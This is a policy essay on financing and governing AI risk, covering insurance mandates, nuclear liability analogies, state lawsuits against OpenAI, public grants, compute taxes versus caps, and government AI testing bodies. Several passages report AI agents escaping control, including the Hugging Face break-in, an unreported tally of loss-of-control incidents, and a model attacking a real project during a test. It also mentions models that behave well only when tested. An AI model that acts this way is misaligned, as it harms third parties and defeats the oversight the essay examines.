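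Compulsory insurance adds an insurer's money to the company's own. It also gives the insurer a reason to demand precautions, but only if the insurer can see whether the company takes them. Shavell warns that if the insurer can't, compulsory insurance may make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents.

Private insurance can reduce accidents, as the case of underground fuel tanks shows. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that leaks fell by more than 20 percent when Michigan closed a public fund that paid to clean them up and tank owners had to turn to private insurers. But insurers can check a tank's age and construction and have data on thousands of leaks, while they have no comparable way to judge whether an AI model might escape human control.

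Insurers also lack the money to cover the largest disasters. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, estimates that any one business can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. The developer in the example would need at least $30 billion of cover before the precaution was worth buying.

Trout still supports a narrow mandate that would require a few frontier developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance for named catastrophes and bar them from buying it from their own subsidiaries. Trout expects this to push them into founding a shared insurer that would study those risks full time. Because $2 billion is small next to the possible harm, the main benefit would be the insurer's pressure on overconfident, competing companies. Ordinary insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of insurance might cost 6 to 10 percent of the insured amount, or $18 million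 to $30 million for a $300 million policy.

**The state as insurer of last resort.** Trout also suggests that governments could insure disasters too large for the market and charge developers a fee based on their risk, which would work like a tax on that risk. A company that could never pay for a catastrophe can usually afford a fee based on a small chance of one. But officials have to estimate that chance and lower the fee for real precautions. If they put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, they would charge $100 million instead of $1 billion, and the developer would skip a precaution that the higher fee would have made worthwhile. Free government cover would be worse, because it would protect the company without giving it any reason to be careful.

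### How nuclear insurance works

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the operator of an American nuclear plant responsible for paying victims of a serious accident, whoever caused it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the act caps this liability at the amount of insurance available to the industry.

Since 2024, the operator of each large plant has had to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, these contributions come to about $15 billion. Beyond that, Congress has promised to find a way to compensate victims but has not set money aside. The Japanese government puts the total cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, including the clean-up of the plant, at more than 20 trillion yen, which is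 well over $100 billion.

Nobody has shown that this system made plants safer. Trout reports that insurers' ratings of plants correlate with measures of safety, but this may only mean that insurers recognise a well-run plant. There are also no uninsured American plants to compare them with. Under the second layer, each operator pays for the others' accidents, which should give operators a reason to watch one another. But Congress created that layer in 1975, and operators did not set up their inspection body, INPO, until after Three Mile Island in 1979. Each reactor's share was only $5 million at first, which may have been too little to matter.

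A similar scheme for AI would have far fewer members. Five developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same $15 billion. Shares that large would give them a strong reason to care about a rival's safety, but the accident would probably already have bankrupted one of the five.

### The insurance market in 2026

Most insurance that now covers AI does so unintentionally. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies whose prices do not reflect it. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies, while cover written specifically for AI is still new and inconsistent. Many of the paper's contributors work in insurance and would gain from a larger market, but they describe its current state unfavorably.

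Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but AI is improving so fast that those losses quickly become a poor guide. Insurers also count on accidents happening separately, but three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business AI systems, so one flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues think that cover worth billions of dollars is achievable by 2030, but that the most extreme risks will need special arrangements such as a developers' mutual insurer or government support. For now, Trout writes, policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, so a company that buys insurance today gets little cover for a catastrophe.

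### California and Florida go to court

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI because the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). OpenAI responds that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

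California is seeking court orders, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. It is not asking for damages to compensate Hugging Face. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if the judge counted every misleading statement to a customer. The court orders probably matter more than the penalties, since they could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. A judge who issued such orders would in effect be writing safety rules for one company, and would need much the same expertise as a regulator.

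Florida's suit against OpenAI is closer to ordinary liability. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state filed the suit in June, alleges negligence and strict liability among other things, and seeks damages as well as penalties. The suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. It concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, so a win for Florida would do little to establish who pays for a catastrophe.

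If Congress enacted the liability clause in the SAFE AI Act draft, a developer would find it harder to argue that it is not responsible for an autonomous agent's actions. But liability alone would not help a developer pay for a disaster whose costs exceed its assets.

### Who is left to sue

Liability is most useful against early, limited losses of control over AI. The developer is usually easy to identify, has records of what its model did, and can pay for a break-in or a damaged network. If such incidents share causes with larger failures, having to pay for them gives the developer a reason to fix those causes. But a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that kills millions, and if people permanently lost control, there might be no working court to hear the case.

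Someone who deliberately misuses a model may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. Victims could instead sue the company whose model was used, but they would have to show that the model made a difference and that the company should be liable for somebody else's crime. Suing is harder when the model is open-weight, because the attacker can run it privately and its developer may be in another country.

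Companies in an AI race are easy to find and often rich, but victims can sue over the harm the race leads to, not over the race itself. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it falls behind may also care little about a lawsuit that could bankrupt it later. Governments that race are largely immune from such suits. Prosecutors can charge people who try to seize power and fail, and prison is likely to deter them more than damages would, but plotters who succeed may control the courts.

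## When does public money buy safety?

Public money suits a target that is willing to act but lacks the means, such as a hospital that cannot afford security staff. It also suits public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay, so no firm can earn enough by selling them. A published method for keeping AI systems under control would be a public good because any developer could use it without helping to fund it.

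Governments use money against danger in four ways.

| Use of money | What the government pays or charges for | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for effort | Work, whether or not it succeeds, as with research grants | Nobody can describe the result in advance |
| Paying for results | A finished product or a solved problem, as with prizes and purchase commitments | Officials can test the result |
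| Buying danger | Something hazardous, to take it out of circulation | The owner will sell and cannot easily make more |
| Charging for risk | Each unit of a risky activity, as with a pollution tax | Officials can measure the activity and can accept some of it |

### Vaccines that governments promised to buy

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Under the terms described in *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), a manufacturer promised to supply a certain number of doses every year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return it got a share of the fund equal to its share of the 200 million doses that poor countries needed annually. GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million doses a year, so each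 got 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million, paid as a bonus on early sales. This link to capacity mattered because, with only a flat bonus per dose, a lone supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, just more slowly.

The vaccines have reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Nobody knows how many of those lives the commitment saved, because suitable vaccines were already in late trials when it began. The closest comparison is the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international buyer, Gavi, supported over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. The commitment probably sped up the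 rollout, although a single comparison is weak evidence and Kremer and colleagues helped to design the scheme.

A purchase commitment went badly when the US government used it for a vaccine that was far from ready. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress created Project BioShield, a $5.6 billion programme to stockpile treatments against biological and other weapons. Its first and largest contract, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006), promised VaxGen, a small company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had to deliver the first 25 million within two years, and the government would pay only on delivery. The government cancelled the contract in December 2006 because VaxGen had missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial.

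*Project Bioshield* (2007), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that one official had put the chance of success at 80 to 90 percent, while VaxGen had put it at 10 to 15 percent. By VaxGen's estimate, the contract had an expected value of about $88 million to $132 million, while developing a vaccine can cost $500 million to $1.2 billion. The contract removed the risk that nobody would buy the vaccine, but VaxGen still bore the risk that the vaccine would fail. The contract also disrupted earlier research contracts, because officials cancelled some of the research milestones to free money for work that was behind schedule. Congress then changed the law to let companies receive up to half of an award for reaching milestones before delivery.

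Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for covid-19 vaccines, paid for both effort and results. It began in May 2020 and committed roughly $18 billion that year, most of it to vaccine candidates from six companies using three technologies. The government ordered doses in advance and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Regulators authorised the first two that December. Two of the six never won American authorisation, but the programme had backed enough candidates to succeed despite some failures. It is uncertain how much time the programme saved. Pfizer accepted an advance order worth $1.95 billion but no American research money, whereas Moderna relied on the government for both.

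Like vaccines, some defences against AI misuse can be clearly tested to see whether they work, so a government could promise to buy protective masks that meet a filtration standard, or offer prizes for software that repairs security flaws. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a prize contest for such software that ended in August 2025. In the final, the teams' AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43. The top three teams shared $8.5 million.

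Nobody could yet write a similar contract for a method that keeps a superhuman AI system under control, because no test would show that the supplier had delivered it. Grants suit this problem better, because a government that paid for good behaviour on today's tests might get models that behave well only during tests.

### Buying danger

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, enough for about 20,000 bombs. Russia diluted it into reactor fuel, and an American company resold the fuel to power plants. By the time deliveries ended in 2013, Russia had earned about $17 billion, or less than $1 million for each bomb's worth of uranium. Electricity companies paid for most of the fuel, so the deal cost taxpayers little.

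The Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress created in 1991, paid to guard and dismantle former Soviet weapons. It typically cost a few hundred million dollars a year and helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads in total. Arms treaties already required many of these cuts, so the money did not cause all of them. But dismantling missiles is expensive, and the governments that had inherited them were nearly bankrupt. Once Russia was richer and its relations with the United States had worsened, it let most of the cooperation lapse.

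Western governments also paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 Russian scientists. About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists with Western grants were less likely to say so, but the grants may have gone to people who were already less inclined to leave.

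Governments have fewer chances to remove a danger by buying it in AI than they do with nuclear weapons. Turning weapons uranium into reactor fuel makes it unusable in a bomb, but someone who sells a model's weights can keep a copy. Paying for reports of software flaws works better, because once users install a fix, the flaw is useless even to attackers who already knew about it. Many companies offer rewards for such reports for this reason. Paying scientists to avoid dangerous work would cost far more in AI than it did in 1990s Russia, where many physicists were going unpaid.

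### Taxes and limits

If an activity is both useful and risky, a government can tax it or limit its amount. A tax fixes what companies pay for each additional unit but leaves the amount uncertain (Pizer 1997, *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*), while a limit fixes the amount but leaves the cost uncertain. With perfect information, a government could get the same result either way. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out which is better when the government is unsure of companies' costs.

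Let q be the amount of restraint, such as the computing power that AI developers refrain from using. Society gains B(q) from this restraint, and it costs developers C(q). The advantage of a tax over a limit is approximately

Δ ≈ σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

Δ is the average gain from choosing the tax over the limit, so the limit is better when Δ is negative. The marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of restraint, and σ² is the variance of the government's error in estimating it. C″ is how fast the marginal cost rises as restraint increases. B″ is how fast the marginal benefit, the benefit of one more unit, changes as restraint increases. It is normally negative because the first units of restraint prevent the most harm. The tax is better if marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls, and the limit is better if the reverse is true.

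Suppose each unit of restraint makes the next one $1 billion more expensive (C″ = 1), and the government overestimates or underestimates the marginal cost by $2 billion (σ² = 4). Under a tax, developers then choose two more or two fewer units of restraint than the government planned. If each unit lowers the benefit of the next by $4 billion (B″ = −4), Δ is −8 + 2 = −6, so the limit is better by $6 billion on average. If each unit lowers it by only $0.25 billion (B″ = −0.25), Δ is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, so the tax is better by $1.5 billion on average.

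When damage rises steeply, it is worth fixing the amount, because falling two units short can be disastrous, while two extra units add little safety. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the aircraft may be wasteful, but offering a price and getting too few would be worse. When each unit does about the same damage, missing the planned amount matters less, and a tax lets companies cut back more when doing so is cheap. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that this favours a tax on carbon dioxide, because a few years of emissions add only a tiny fraction to the total in the atmosphere.

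### A compute tax or a compute cap

Suppose any model trained with more than a known amount of computing power could escape human control. Damage would jump at that threshold, so a cap on computing power would be much better than a tax, which a rich enough developer could simply pay.

The case for a cap weakens if nobody knows where the danger begins. If the threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere between 10^26 and 10^28 operations, each extra operation in that range would add the same expected damage. Under the formula, a tax would then be the better choice, though it might have to be enormous.

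But the formula assumes that errors about costs and benefits are unrelated. Weitzman shows that a limit becomes more attractive relative to a tax if restraint tends to be most expensive when it is most valuable. This may well be true of AI, because a breakthrough that makes training more productive could raise both profits and danger. A fixed tax would then deter developers least when their models were most dangerous.

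A cap could also come with tradable permits. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) points to the European Union's carbon market as a model. The EU issued too many permits at first and their price crashed, but regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent. Subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed. Trading is harder to defend for AI because the danger may depend more on the largest training run than on the total, and one developer could buy up the permits to train a single enormous model.

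A tax or cap on computing power targets risk only indirectly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk, and advises against using it alone to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that better algorithms reduce the compute a capability requires. If that requirement halved every year, a cap set at one eighth of today's level would no longer block the capability after three years.

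*Position* (2026) argues for taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, rather than compute, because a company that halved its computing per token would also halve its compute tax. A token tax makes sense for recovering economic losses from automation. It would be a poor choice for preventing catastrophe, since it would tax millions of harmless chatbot conversations and miss a dangerous model that its developer never released.

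An AI tax has practical advantages. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that tax agencies already know how to collect and audit payments, that the revenue could pay for AI regulators, and that the US Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority. They also warn that companies may pay the tax without changing what they do, or move their computing abroad. A general compute tax would also make safety research more expensive, because that research needs chips too. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which uses a model of competing developers, finds that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. A tax on large training runs, with an exemption for safety work and a limit on the size of any run, would avoid some of these problems if officials could tell safety work from other research.

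### What governments spend on AI safety

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a grant fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund received more than 800 applications and chose 60. One winner, the non-profit LawZero, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. AISI announced the grants in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

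Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has also set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for research on safe AI systems. In July 2025, the White House called for funding similar to Britain's, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

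Public budgets for defence against cyberattacks and disease are much larger. In 2024 the US cyber defence agency, CISA, had about $3 billion, and BARDA, which funds vaccines and drugs against pandemics and biological attacks, had about $1 billion. These defences can help whether or not an attacker used AI.

Private spending on AI is far larger still. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made about $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. At that rate, they spent as much as the Alignment Project's total funding in under an hour. Data centres cost far more than researchers, so the gap does not by itself prove that governments spend too little.

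Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates what would be worthwhile. In his model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of life. His cautious figures are:

- effectiveness of 0.01, meaning that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level
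- a 1 percent risk of extinction
- a remaining life worth 180 years of an average American's consumption

Multiplying them gives 1.8 percent. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified, even with no weight on future generations. For the United States, that would be about $300 billion a year.

The exceptions are scenarios in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones has to assume how well spending works, because nobody has measured it. Alignment research could not use close to $300 billion a year today, but vaccine factories and secure software could use much more than they now get.

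Public money may also do more good if it is spent early. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its chips among serving customers, researching safety and building stronger models. Safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage. In one scenario, moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The size of that benefit depends on assumptions about risk that nobody can yet check, but the reason for starting early is sound.

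### Would the work happen anyway?

A grant achieves little if it pays for work that a company would have funded itself. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared small energy technology companies that narrowly won US government grants with others that narrowly lost. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital, but larger follow-up grants had no such effect. University researchers who cannot afford chips probably resemble the companies that gained from early grants. A frontier developer already has billions of dollars, so it might use a grant for work it had planned anyway and spend its own money on something else.

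Governments cannot count on private money for safety research, either. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a team researching how to control superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

Another objection is that safety research can make AI more capable. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models do what people want, and the method then helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Gan finds little downside to committing a fixed share of compute to safety research before anyone knows how well the research works, unless it also speeds up AI development.

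Both objections are strongest for research that improves products, since companies already have a reason to pay for it. Governments can reduce both problems by funding work with little commercial value, such as better tests for deception or attempts to show that a popular safety method fails.

Money has less influence on a developer that does not want to be careful. Suppose publicly funded researchers found a reliable way to control advanced AI, but it made training 30 percent more expensive. A government could offer to cover the extra cost in return for inspections, and a developer worried mainly about money might accept. A developer that expected to gain a decisive lead by moving faster would probably refuse, and the government would need a law to make it use the method. The research funding would still have been worthwhile, because without it the law might have had no reliable method to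 require.

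## When should government do the job itself?

A government may do better with direct provision, using its own staff and equipment, when protective work is hard to specify in a contract. It can buy protective masks because it can write down a filtration standard and test the masks on delivery. A contract with a firm that tests AI models can set the number of tests, but it can hardly define how thoroughly the testers should look for a danger that nobody has thought of.

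### What a contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyzes when public staff do better than a contractor. In the model, a manager runs a facility such as a prison under a contract that covers only the basic service. The manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). The manager can also put effort i into improving quality, which raises quality by β(i), net of expenses. The contract cannot specify all such changes in advance, so neither kind violates it.

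A contractor can cut costs without permission, and therefore keeps the whole saving and ignores the lost quality. To earn more for a better service, the contractor has to renegotiate, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. A public employee needs approval for both kinds of change, and has a weak bargaining position because the government could carry out part of any idea with a different manager. If λ is the share of the gain that depends on this particular employee, the two managers' rewards are:

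- contractor: c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i
- public employee: (λ/2)(c(e) − b(e) + β(i)) − e − i

The contractor generally works harder at both tasks but cuts costs too far. Suppose, in millions of dollars, that cost-cutting effort saves 4√e, quality effort adds 4√i, and half of any gain depends on the employee. The net benefit to society is then:

| Quality lost per dollar saved | Contractor | Public employee |
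|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $5.4 million | $2.9 million |
| 50 cents | $3.0 million | $2.2 million |
| 80 cents | $0.6 million | $1.8 million |

In this example, the public employee does better once each dollar saved destroys more than about 63 cents' worth of quality.

Evidence from prisons gives the model some support. *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Mukherjee 2021) found that inmates in Mississippi's private prisons served about 90 days longer than they would have in public ones. Private prisons recorded more conduct violations, which can delay release. The extra days cost the state about half of what it had saved by contracting.

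The basic model assumes that officials want what is best for society and that public managers are easier to replace. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* instead attributes public managers' weak incentives to softer budgets, meaning the government is more willing to cover their losses.

One reason to have public staff test AI models is that a contractor on a fixed fee could save money by testing less, and the client might never notice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). But tests also go out of date quickly, so someone has to keep inventing better ones, and under the contracting model, contractors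 have the stronger incentive to do that.

### Secrecy and independent investigation

Some work requires secrets that a government will not share widely. For instance, testers have to compare a model's answers with classified facts to judge whether it could help somebody build a nuclear weapon.

Accident investigators need independence from the companies they investigate. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident. It began in 1967 within the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent in the mid-1970s so that it could criticise the department. The NTSB cannot fine anyone or write rules, and lawyers cannot use its findings on cause in a lawsuit for damages.

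Two Boeing 737 crashes, in 1991 and 1994, killed 157 people. The NTSB could not at first explain the 1991 crash. It investigated the 1994 crash for more than four years, while Boeing argued that the pilots might have been at fault. In 1999, the NTSB concluded that the rudder had probably moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. It later blamed the same fault for the 1991 crash, and the FAA ordered a redesign of the rudder controls. An investigator who depended on Boeing for work would have had a reason to accept the company's explanation.

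The NTSB's weakness is that others decide whether to act on its advice. After a fuel tank exploded on a TWA flight in 1996 and killed 230 people, the NTSB urged the FAA to make the vapour in such tanks less flammable. The FAA did not require this until 2008.

The United States has no such board for AI. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI did not tell the public about most of the incidents in which it lost control of agents. A board that could demand the records of every serious incident would not have to rely on what the company chose to reveal.

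### Inspectors who stay on site

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors permanently at power plants in 1978. Most sites have at least two, who can go almost anywhere in the plant without notice. The NRC normally moves inspectors within seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff.

No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, but the industry's own inspections and stricter rules began around the same time, so nobody can tell how much the resident inspectors contributed. They have missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. The damage had grown for years while NRC inspectors worked at the site. Peach Bottom had resident inspectors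 too, but the NRC learned from a tip that operators there were sleeping on duty.

Better evidence comes from banking, where the largest American banks also have government examiners on site. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors because of their size rank within their Federal Reserve district. Banks that received more attention made safer loans, without lower profits or slower growth. But bank examiners have decades of data on which loans go bad, and nobody has comparable data on dangerous AI models.

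### Submarines that stopped sinking

In April 1963 the American submarine Thresher sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme that covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it surface after flooding. Builders must document each part's material, manufacturing and tests. Managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a technical requirement on their own, and a separate safety staff audits the work.

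The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard before it had gone through the full SUBSAFE programme. Losses were already becoming rarer, with only three between the end of the Second World War and 1963. Even at that slower rate, the Navy would have lost about ten submarines since SUBSAFE began. Better designs probably deserve some of the credit, but the drop is too large to be explained by luck.

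SUBSAFE addresses a hazard that engineers understand, and they can test whether a weld holds at a given pressure. AI developers cannot test in the same way whether a model is under control. They could more easily copy SUBSAFE's division of roles, so that the manager who wants to launch a model cannot also waive its safety requirements.

Private companies build the Navy's submarines, and the Navy depends partly on their honesty. Over about three decades, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified strength tests for more than 240 batches of steel meant for submarines. A government that relies on private test results for AI would need to repeat some of the tests itself.

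### When the government is the danger

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote nuclear power and to keep it safe. In 1965 researchers working for the AEC calculated that the worst reactor accident could kill 45,000 people, and the commission kept the study from the public until 1973. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for safety and another agency responsible for developing nuclear power. But the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that the NRC still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

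Secrecy can make a government's own accidents worse. In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Because the laboratory's work violated a treaty the Soviet Union had signed, the government had a strong reason to keep inspectors out and doctors uninformed.

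Public facilities that are less secret also tend to break safety rules. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities under American clean air and drinking water laws. The public facilities broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalized. A government that runs a dangerous AI project therefore needs outside supervision at least as much as a company does.

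### The British and American testing bodies

The two best-known government testers of AI differ greatly in size and openness.

| | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce Department |
| Annual budget | £66 million | $10 million or $15 million, depending on the source |
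| Technical staff | More than 100 | A much smaller budget for staff |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Public reports | Frequent | Officials ordered a pause in June 2026 |

The AI Security Institute says it tests leading models before and after release, studies how to control them and advises the government. It also gives away much of its testing software. Its test reports include unwelcome findings. In October 2026, for example, it reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but that further training might undo the effect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models.

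AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its access to models has been under threat. That may give it a reason to avoid offending developers. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. Government testing can also cause incidents, as AISI acknowledged after a model attacked a real software project during a test in July 2026.

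CAISI has less money and less stability than AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, while the think tank IFP gives an operating budget of $15 million. If each employee costs $250,000 in total, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

In April 2026 the administration removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Representative Ro Khanna's letter to the commerce secretary (2026). Burns's successor resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the head of CAISI's parent agency, NIST, would fill in. CAISI still had no permanent director in November. By then it was also reporting informally to the White House, according to two former officials cited by ABC News. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)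 described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. Being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money, but could also make its officials less willing to publish findings that embarrass the administration.

CAISI's publishing record is confusing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews. The agency nevertheless assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, jointly with AISI in July, and its website lists a report on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

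The administration has also renamed CAISI as CAISSI, and the duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* resemble the AEC's double role. CAISSI tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it must also help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards and oppose foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. An agency with those duties may hesitate to report that a leading American model is unsafe.

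### What the testers can demand

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue in revised form. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute defines CAISI's responsibilities, so more money alone might not give it enough authority.

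An executive order of June 2026 added a separate review for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, the government asks developers for up to 30 days of access before they release such a model to selected partners. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order does not let the government approve or block a launch. OpenAI still limited the launch of GPT-5.6 when the government asked. The administration finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

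Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside would catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Using them would be a compromise between the government doing the work itself and hiring an ordinary contractor, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

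### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act draft would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the NRC places inspectors at nuclear plants. They could test a model before the company used it internally, read the records of failed safety tests and question the engineers. They could also notice when a model changed after its last formal test, which is the kind of change the FAA missed in Boeing's MCAS program.

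The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely more on licensed private verifiers. Private firms can pay more, hire faster and compete to invent better tests. Hart and colleagues find that competition between contractors typically strengthens the case for using them, but the customer in their analysis is the government, which wants good work. If developers choose the verifier, competition may reward the least rigorous one.

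A government could correct much of this by assigning and paying the verifiers itself, as in the Gujarat experiment, but it would still need skilled staff of its own to repeat some of their tests. Government evaluators inside the companies could do this, while private verifiers did most of the routine testing.

Evaluators on site may come to sympathise with the developer's staff or hope to get a job there. Rotating evaluators helps with the first problem. For the second, Congress could copy its rule for senior bank examiners, who may not work for a bank they supervised until a year after leaving the government. Developers would also worry about trade secrets, and foreign spies could try to recruit the evaluators. These risks justify security checks and criminal penalties for leaks, but weapons companies that host government inspectors face the same problems.

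### Pay and computing power

If five frontier developers each hosted 20 evaluators at a full cost of $500,000 per person, the programme would cost $50 million a year. That is five times CAISI's reported $10 million budget but less than AISI's.

Government would find it harder to recruit evaluators than to fund them. Most American civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year, while AI companies offer some researchers millions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has attracted top technical staff despite paying less than private employers, and its senior researchers include people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Interesting work and early access to models evidently make up for some of the difference in pay. They may be enough to staff an institute of a few hundred people, but probably not one that needed thousands.

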